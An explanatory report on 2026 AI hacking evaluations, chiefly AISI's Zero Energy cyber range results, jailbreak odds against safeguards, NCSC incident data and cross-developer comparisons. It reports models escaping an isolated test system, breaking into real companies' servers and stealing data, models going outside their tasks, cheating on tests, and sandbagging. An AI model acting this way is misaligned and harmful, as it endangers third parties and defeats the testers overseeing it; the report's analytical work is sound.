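The early ranges were small and weakly defended, and by May the best model could complete both. AISI therefore built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cybersecurity. In December 2026, AISI published results from the hardest, Zero Energy.

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work took five months. The designers used *threat modelling*, which means working out who might attack a system and how, then building defences to match. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls.

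The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route through Zero Energy's network. On the earlier range, a model could succeed by finding weaknesses the testers had left for it. On Zero Energy, AISI could not be sure in advance that a solution existed, and any route a model found would be one the designers and reviewers had missed. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can discover and exploit such a route on their own.

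AISI tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in the testing infrastructure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its true success rate on this range. That is much higher than in the first results on The Last Ones, where the best model failed in most runs despite the planted route.

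GPT-6.2 Astra's widely reported figures, 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50, come from its fastest run. Its typical run took nearly three times as long. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it. The five months are not an estimate of how long human attackers would take to break in.

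The way the models succeeded impressed AISI as much as the success rate. AISI said both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses about the network, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. This matters because networks that follow standard security practice are harder to break into with well-known techniques alone, but their owners may not have prepared for an attacker that can work out new ones.

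#### Safeguards and the missing security team

The AI Security Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not reflect public use. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, also used a pre-release version. OpenAI told The Guardian that it later launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access.

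Although Zero Energy has automated controls, no security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. The test therefore could not show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access once someone noticed them, so it provides only limited evidence about attacks on real companies.

The network is also smaller than most corporate ones and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this could make it easier or harder to attack. A smaller network offers fewer ways in but leaves the attacker less to search. Having no real users probably made the range harder in one respect, because attackers often get in by deceiving employees.

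#### The unintended foothold

AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. The models had no login details or internet access, but AISI says they began as if an attacker had already got a foothold in the network.

The error matters most for claims that the models "broke in" to a hardened company. The test showed that the models could find their own way to the goal from inside the network, without a password. An outside attacker would first have to get past the internet-facing systems, and the test did not establish that the models could do this.

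The mistake affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because models start with a foothold there too. Zero Energy still has stronger controls than that range and no planted route. AISI considers it significantly harder but can't say by how much. The next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

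#### How large was the jump?

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. At face value, these results suggest that models went from being unable to attack such a network to doing so reliably within a few months.

Irregular's results suggest a large but less abrupt improvement. On CyScenarioBench, which contains many scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A single range can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. If Zero Energy has one or two very difficult steps, a model slightly below the necessary level will fail every time, while one slightly above it may nearly always succeed. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

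Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category.

Zero Energy cannot reveal such limits, because the Astra models have already saturated it. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the range could measure. The two Astra models had identical success rates on completed runs, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 64% shorter than its predecessor's and its median cost was 61% lower.

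OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its scheme for classifying dangerous abilities. One criterion is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI says its results support the rating. The support is strongest for the novelty of the attack, since nobody had planted a route, and weaker for "hardened" and "from start to finish", because the network had no human defenders and the models started with an accidental foothold.

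AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new evaluations the first time the institute ran them. AISI has revised its forecasts upwards several times this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

When AISI published these results, it had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy but planned to test other developers' models. It has also run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 did not complete the institute's hardest range, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

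## What do the scores say about attacks on real systems?

A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so under the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound, because the model can do at least this much. A model that solves 60% of a suite's hacking tasks will probably solve about 60% of further tasks from the same source, but it is harder to predict how it would do against a hospital's network, which does not come from that source.

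Real networks differ from the institutes' tests in several ways. Some differences make the scores too high as a guide to real attacks, and others make them too low.

### No defenders

AISI has not yet published results from a network with a security team, and its early ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The scores therefore overstate how well a model would do against well-defended targets.

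The size of the error depends partly on how often the model retries failed steps. Retries help on a range, but on a watched network each one is another chance for someone to notice. Suppose every action has a 1% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who needs 32 actions would finish 72% of the time (0.99³²), while one who needs 200, because many of them fail, would finish only 13% of the time.

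Irregular scores evasion, the skill of getting past security tools, separately from other hacking skills. Its average success rates on self-contained challenges were:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Only GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, yet the two evasion scores are almost the same. The newer model therefore seems much better at attacking networks but no better at hiding. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

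After testing Mythos Preview in April, the AI Security Institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that watches individual machines for intruders. Until it publishes results from those ranges, its scores are little evidence of whether a model can stay hidden.

### A foothold and a planted route

AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained some access to the network, so the scores are also too high for an attacker who has to start outside it.

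Test scores may be a fairly accurate guide to attacks on real systems that are badly maintained. In one of Irregular's tests, the name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a set-up mistake had connected the test to the internet. An OpenAI model attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. OpenAI says the model got in through a basic vulnerability, then found and used login details for the site.

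Similar accidents happened at other companies. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, a report for the security news site The Record, Martin (2026) writes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These accidents show that models can get into some real systems from outside without any sophisticated technique, but there are too few of them to show how often models would succeed against real companies.

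The planted weaknesses in AISI's early ranges have a less predictable effect. They guarantee a route for the attacker, which a real network may not have, so the scores are too high for a well-kept network. But a neglected network may have several accidental routes and be easier to attack than a range with one planted route. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with long-standing weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. Zero Energy has no planted route, so its results don't have this problem.

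ExploitBench has a related weakness, because the software flaws it uses are already public. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the blog of the Italian technology company noze, cites OpenAI figures showing that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen discussions of the older flaws in its training data, or the newer flaws may be harder. The 39% score is probably the better guide to how well the model could exploit a flaw that became public last week.

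### Safeguards, tools and budgets

The institutes switch off safeguards when they test models, so an ordinary user could do less with the public version than the scores indicate. The scores may be about right for an attacker with a working jailbreak.

OpenAI's published refusal rates suggest how much the safeguards help. If an attacker tried five independent jailbreaks, each with the average chance of success, at least one would work 93% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Jailbreaks are not fully independent, because a defence that stops one often stops others like it. A long attack also needs the model to keep helping for hours, which gives OpenAI time to detect it through monitoring. The success rates for a complete attack could therefore be much lower, although a skilled attacker will have better jailbreaks than average.

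The tests run the models in simpler agent programs than a skilled attacker might build, so the scores underestimate what the models could do in a real attack. Attackers can also use existing *agentic offensive frameworks*, which are programs that direct a model through an attack. Security testers originally developed them to check their clients' defences.

Capped budgets also make the scores too low, by an amount that depends on the attacker's aims. A state that wants to break into one ministry can spend far more than AISI allows per attempt. A criminal gang that wants to try a thousand companies has to keep the cost of each attempt down. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per success on Zero Energy, a thousand successful attacks of that kind would cost $168,000. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), from the news desk of the IT firm KBY Technologies, concludes that price is unlikely to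 stop a motivated attacker. That seems right for a target worth millions, but perhaps not for a small shop.

Cheating can push scores up as well, unless the testers read the record of the run and notice it.

Nobody has measured most of these errors, so a range score can't be converted into the probability of breaking into a particular company. The AI Security Institute drew a narrower conclusion from Mythos Preview's success in April, which was that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Zero Energy extends that conclusion to a network that is better protected but still has no human defenders.

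### The inability argument

In 2024, testers could accept most of these shortcomings because they used the scores mainly to show what models could not do. This *inability argument* held that a model that failed the tests was not capable enough to cause serious harm, so its developer could safely release it.

Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could make this argument about hacking. They wrote it as part of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument has four steps:

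1. The developer describes the ways in which someone could do unacceptable damage with the model, such as an unskilled criminal using it to attack a company.
2. For each of these, it chooses test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of the attack.
3. It tests the model under conditions that should bring out its full ability.
4. If the model fails, the developer argues that it could not carry out the real attack either.

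A test that is easier than a real attack helps show what a model probably can't do. A model that failed on a range with a planted route and no defenders was unlikely to succeed on a real network with defenders and no planted route.

The argument could fail if a model looks weaker in tests than it is. A dangerous model could fail a test because it was given a poor agent program or too few tokens. It might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

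High scores undermined the inability argument more directly, because that argument depends on the model failing. By April 2026 the best models were solving most expert-level tasks and completing The Last Ones. OpenAI's own assessments also rose over the following months. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models "High", the level below "Critical". While Astra was still in development, OpenAI said the model's early results were too strong to rule out "Critical".

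A high score removes one reason to think a model is safe to release, but it doesn't prove that releasing it would be dangerous, because many real attacks are harder than the tests.

Developers could make the argument again with harder tests, but a model's failure on a harder test is less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, but many real networks are less well protected than the one in that test, and the failure does not show that they would be safe from the model. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's "Elite" challenges is reassuring for owners of the best-protected systems but nearly irrelevant to everyone else.

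A developer whose model passes the tests therefore needs another argument for releasing it. The developer can argue that its safeguards will hold, that only trustworthy people will have access, or that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

### Safer tests and less realistic ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests, as was common in the field, to measure the most that the models could do. After the August 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people, it resumed most of its paused cyber tests with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of the agents' actions.

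Restricting internet access makes the tests safer but less like real attacks. A human attacker can look up documentation, download tools and rent servers, while a model without the internet has only what the testers have installed and what it remembers from training. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to keeping attack scenarios realistic. Irregular ran some of the tests that went wrong, so it has an interest in defending its methods, but the point is sound, and cutting off access probably makes scores too low.

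It also makes old and new results harder to compare. If a model tested in November scores no higher than one tested in June, the newer model may be no better, or it may have had fewer resources. Live monitoring causes a smaller problem. When it stops a run because the model has gone outside its task, testers have to decide whether to count the run as a failure or leave it out. This choice has the most effect on the scores of models that go outside their task most often.

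This objection applies less to the Zero Energy results. The models succeeded without internet access, and the lack of access can't have inflated their scores.

The industry has not settled on an answer. Security companies have isolated their test systems from the internet for a generation to keep dangerous software from causing damage outside. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes AI companies debating how to learn what models can do in the real world without endangering real companies. The debate became more urgent after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test system, broken into another company's servers and stolen confidential information.

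### What defenders have seen

If test scores are a useful guide to real attacks, those attacks should have changed as models improved. Britain's NCSC can see some of this change directly because it handles serious incidents.

In its 2025 assessment of the years up to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more states and criminals to break into systems. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the June warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

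Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had used agentic offensive frameworks against organisations in several sectors. The NCSC named six of these frameworks, of which Artex was getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

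This is the most direct evidence in the UK's figures and warnings that AI has had an effect, because investigators linked particular tools to particular incidents. The NCSC said the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on many targets at once. They can take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

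We can't tell from "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks how large the increase was, or whether attacks increased overall. Some of these attackers may have broken into the same organisations before with older tools. Better detection could also account for part of the increase, since the frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network traffic and investigators now know what to look for.

The attacks also look different from the original research the Astra models did on Zero Energy. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the real incidents were new, and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. Attackers ran the frameworks on cheap open models or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers. So far, AI seems to be increasing the number and speed of familiar attacks more than it is making new kinds possible.

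This roughly matches what the NCSC expected. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make their work faster, larger in scale and more efficient. The frameworks' noisy behaviour also fits Irregular's flat evasion scores, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

### Figures that only coincide with AI

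Other statistics have risen over the same period, but they don't show that AI caused the rise. The NCSC's 2025 review recorded a 50% increase in "highly significant" incidents, which seriously affect the government, the economy or the public (Jarnecki, 2025, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*). The review appeared months before any model completed one of AISI's ranges, so models that could carry out whole attacks on their own can't explain the increase. AI may still have helped some of those attackers with smaller jobs, such as writing convincing emails.

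Hostile states had been linked to 200 attacks on critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The count doesn't separate out attacks that used AI, and without a figure for the same period in 2025, it doesn't show whether attacks increased. States carried out three-quarters of the attacks on such infrastructure over the past year, and they had skilled hackers long before they had capable AI models.

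The record number of patches is harder to classify, because it measures how many flaws have been repaired, not how many of them attackers had used. Defenders have been using AI to search for flaws, which is a plausible reason for the surge.

### The race to patch

Attackers can use a flaw from the time they learn how to exploit it until the target installs the patch. AI could lengthen this period by helping attackers start sooner.

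Attackers were already quick to exploit disclosed vulnerabilities before the latest models appeared. According to UKAuthority, the NCSC said in 2025 that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and predicted that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The fall to days is weak evidence of an effect of AI, since attackers also became better organised over those years and had older tools to automate their work.

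The effect of a shorter delay between disclosure and attack depends on how fast the target patches. If attackers start using a flaw five days after its disclosure and a company installs the patch after 30 days, the company is exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' delay to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, an increase of only 16%. A company that patches after five days goes from zero days of exposure to four.

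Faster exploitation therefore mainly reduces the advantage that organisations gain by patching quickly. For organisations that patch slowly, the number of attackers is a greater threat than their speed. If AI also doubled the number of attempts each day, the company that patches after 30 days would face more than twice as many attempts on the same flaw as before.

Many organisations will find it hard to patch faster. In May 2026, the NCSC told them in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* to expect a wave of patches for problems that had built up over decades. Some old systems no longer receive patches, so their owners have to replace them. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists skills shortages, high costs and unclear responsibility among the reasons public bodies are slow to replace them. Funding decisions have also tended to favour projects with quick, predictable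 returns over long-term security.

Attackers can automate their work more easily than defenders can. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that an exploit either works or fails, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from. Defence often has no such signal, and a mistake such as a faulty patch may shut down the systems it was supposed to protect, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

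### The December 2026 warning

On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier models changes how every organisation should assess its risks, and that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Its advice includes disconnecting anything that does not need to be on the internet and patching the rest within hours, not days.

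The warning is roughly in line with the test evidence. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic security standards. The NCSC also said that Zero Energy did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.

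The November report of a marked rise was based on real incidents, while the December warning is mainly a forecast based on a laboratory result. The incidents so far have involved cheap models and familiar weaknesses. The NCSC expects openly available models to become comparable to the Astra models during 2027, and it wants organisations to fix those weaknesses before then.

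## When are two developers' models equally capable?

News reports often announce that one company's AI model has matched another's at hacking. Such a report can make any of three claims:

- *No detectable difference*: on a particular test, the two models' scores are so close that chance could explain the gap.
- *Equal ability*: the models would succeed equally often on hacking tasks of every kind, if testers could run them as many times as they liked.
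- *Substitutability*: an attacker who lost one model could do the same work with the other, at a similar cost and with a similar risk of being blocked or caught.

Two models may show no clear difference on a test, be equally able, or be substitutes for each other, and each of these claims is stronger than the one before it. Equally able models will rarely show a clear difference on a fair test, but a short or easy test can also fail to separate models of unequal ability. Models that can replace each other in every kind of attack must be about equally able, but equally able models are not substitutes if one has much stronger safeguards or if only a few organisations can use it.

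Two models can differ in overall capability and still both be good enough for a criminal who wants to break into a badly maintained website. Whether one model can replace the other therefore depends on the attacker and the task.

### Six successes against three

In the AI Security Institute's May results on The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, which at face value makes Mythos Preview twice as good.

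With only ten attempts per model, luck can greatly affect the measured success rates. The Wilson method, a common way to calculate confidence intervals from small samples, gives a 95% interval of 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview's true success rate and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5's. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives slightly wider intervals. The two models' intervals overlap widely, but intervals can overlap somewhat even when a difference is real, so comparing the models directly is a better test.

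Fisher's exact test does this by first assuming that the models are equally good. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. Under that assumption, all 167,960 ways of placing the 9 successes among the 20 attempts are equally likely. Mythos Preview gets six or more of the successes in 31,060 of them, and GPT-5.5 does in another 31,060. Together these are 37% of the total, so equally good models would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time, which is a *p-value* of 0.37. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

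The difference between the two models is therefore not statistically significant, but that does not prove them equal. The results are compatible with GPT-5.5's true success rate being anywhere from 60 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview's to 12 points higher. With so few attempts, only a very large gap would be significant. If one model succeeds 3 times in 10, the other needs 9 successes, because 8 gives a p-value of 0.07.

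Showing that two models are equally capable takes far more data than finding a difference between them. Testers must first choose the largest gap they are willing to ignore, then run enough attempts to rule out a larger one. If that gap is 10 percentage points and both models succeed about half the time, they would need more than 400 attempts with each model. AISI's longest attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each, so 400 of them would cost about $34,000.

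Other tests can settle the question more easily. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Mythos Preview completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all of its attempts. Combining the results from the two ranges lowers the p-value to about 0.07. On ExploitBench, one model achieved full code execution on 18 flaws and the other on none. That gap is too large for luck to explain, so the two models differed greatly in at least one skill.

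### Tests that both models nearly max out

When both models solve almost everything on a test, extra attempts do little to reveal a gap. Near the top, a small difference in percentages can hide a large difference in ability. A rise from 94% to 99% multiplies the odds of success by more than six, compared with 1.2 for a rise from 50% to 55%. On Irregular's self-contained network challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only six percentage points below GPT-6 Astra, yet it never solved one of them, Zero Energy, which Astra solved in every completed run.

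The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. In the CyberGym benchmark, models must use known flaws to crash programs, but Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. In ExploitGym, models must achieve full code execution on 898 flaws, and its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow it. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. By that standard, two models that both scored 60% would have done over 90% of what is possible and would have little room left to improve.

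According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so the index is evidence that Mythos Preview leads, but the size of the lead is uncertain. Some of the lead comes from a benchmark that Anthropic created.

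### Two versions under one name

A new checkpoint can change a comparison even if the models' names stay the same. Anthropic had an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one, which it gave to selected organisations on 7 April. Some benchmark results came from the early version, which Epoch AI describes as "very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities". People who said OpenAI had caught up were therefore right about the early version, which Anthropic had already replaced.

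AISI's results on The Last Ones changed in the same way. GPT-5.5 looked level with Anthropic's earlier checkpoint but behind the newer one.

### Level in one skill, far apart in another

Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in writing exploits. It is harder to tell whether the model was also much better at finding flaws, because Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code.

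Vulnerability counts from real software are difficult to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given some companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

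The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, offers a better comparison because its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools had. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result suggests that the gap in finding flaws was smaller than the gap in exploiting them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

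Models can also perform similarly on short tasks but very differently on long ones. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, a long cyber range. AISI could not tell whether models that stall on a range lack a particular hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

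### Equal ability without substitutability

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, as two configurations of the same model with identical weights, so they are certain to have equal underlying ability. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

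An attacker who wanted to write exploits could not simply use Fable 5.1 in place of Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1's safeguards are designed to block such risky requests. Fable 5.1 could replace Mythos 5.1 for finding vulnerabilities in source code, since Anthropic allows all users to do that. A powerful enough jailbreak could remove much of the remaining difference between the models, but Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

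Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also differed in who could use them in the spring. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer. A criminal could open a GPT-5.5 account and look for a jailbreak, but would have had to steal access to Mythos Preview. The two models would therefore not have been equally useful to that criminal even if they had been equally capable.

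Prices can differ widely between models that do the same work. AISI compared costs on the narrow tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a single valuable target might not care about the difference, but an attacker with thousands of targets could find the cheaper model more useful even if it failed more often.

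### Who led in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were the main rivals at hacking throughout the year, although few published tests compared their newest models directly.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Similar scores on AISI's narrow tasks |
| April–May | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | No detectable difference on The Last Ones, but Mythos Preview far ahead on exploits |
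| June–July | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 somewhat ahead on Irregular's attack scenarios |
| September–December | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models |

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones within weeks. It also scored slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6% on AISI's harder narrow tasks, though The Decoder described the gap as within the margin of error. By these measures Anthropic's estimate was much too long, but it looks less wrong for exploit development, where GPT-5.5 had not caught up.

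In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it said was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The most direct comparison is Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which consists of full attack scenarios. Epoch AI reported that Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview 29.2%, and confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Irregular later reported an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the scenarios and budgets had not changed by then, Anthropic had a moderate lead.

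Other results from the summer are less useful for ranking the two companies. UK AISI and CAISI reported in July that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. A difference of one success could easily be due to chance, and the institutes did not name the models. Neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol completed the hardest range AISI tried it on. Models of different ability can all fail a test that is too hard or all pass one that is too easy, so these two failures do not show that the models are equally capable.

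OpenAI then made a large jump with GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, far above the June figure for Mythos 5. But in September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which met or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own cyber tests, so comparing Astra with Mythos 5 may exaggerate OpenAI's lead.

AISI's December results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* cover three models, all from OpenAI, so they do not show which developer leads now or whether any other company has reached the same level. As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts included no cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. AISI may have tested them without publishing the results.

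US policy may be one reason for the missing comparisons. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, among others. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI has still had access to at least one model before release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested in November.

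### Why rivals' models end up close together

Some of the apparent convergence comes from benchmarks saturating, which bunches the leading models' scores near the top even if their abilities differ. But saturation can't explain the results on The Last Ones, which was far from saturated in April and which two companies' models completed within weeks of each other.

The best-supported explanation is that hacking skill is a by-product of general progress. The Decoder reported that AISI took this view after testing GPT-5.5. To attack a network, a model has to read and write code, use tools, and recover from mistakes over many hours. Companies already train models to do these things because customers will pay for them. If this is right, any company with a leading programming model will also have a strong hacking model, even if it didn't set out to build one.

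AISI's doubling time for hacking is close to METR's for software tasks, which fits this explanation. This is fairly weak evidence, however, because greater computing power could have driven both trends. The skills also do not all improve together, since Irregular's evasion scores stayed flat.

Shared methods could explain why general abilities rise together at different companies. AISI dates the faster growth in hacking ability to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and more than one developer soon had them. Recent models also gain more than older ones from large token budgets, which suggests that companies train them for long tasks in similar ways. This evidence is circumstantial because developers keep most details of their training secret. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists broad types of training data, such as public web pages and synthetic data, but not the methods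 needed for a close comparison with OpenAI.

A company can also catch up through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable this way to improve its own open-weight model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's test results fit the accusation. The model did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that collected Fable's answers would get plenty of ordinary code but few exploits.

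The pattern is consistent with distillation but does not prove it, because Moonshot could have produced the same scores by training its model mainly on ordinary programming. If distillation is the explanation, then it spreads general ability more easily than the hacking skills that safeguards block.

Distillation is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 came so close to Mythos Preview. Only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so OpenAI had little opportunity to collect its outputs. GPT-5.5 also matched it on The Last Ones within weeks, which left little time to train on those outputs.

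## How soon do freely downloadable models catch up?

Anthropic and OpenAI can decide who uses their leading models and cut off customers who misuse them. Nobody has that power over an open-weight model once its developer has published it. The best open-weight models have so far been weaker at hacking than the best closed ones, and testers usually express the difference as a lag in months.

### How testers calculate a lag

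Testers give the open-weight model the same tasks they gave to older closed models, and look for the first closed model that did at least as well. Then they subtract one release date from the other:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about four months earlier, in February. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the lag at 4.3 months in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

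Two models rarely have exactly the same score. When an open-weight model scores between two closed ones, its lag can be several months shorter if it is compared with the newer one rather than the older one.

The lag also grows between releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the narrow tasks when it came out in April 2026. If it was still the best open-weight model just before GLM-5.2 came out in June, the lag had grown to about seven months. Published lags are for the day of a release, when open-weight models are closest to the frontier.

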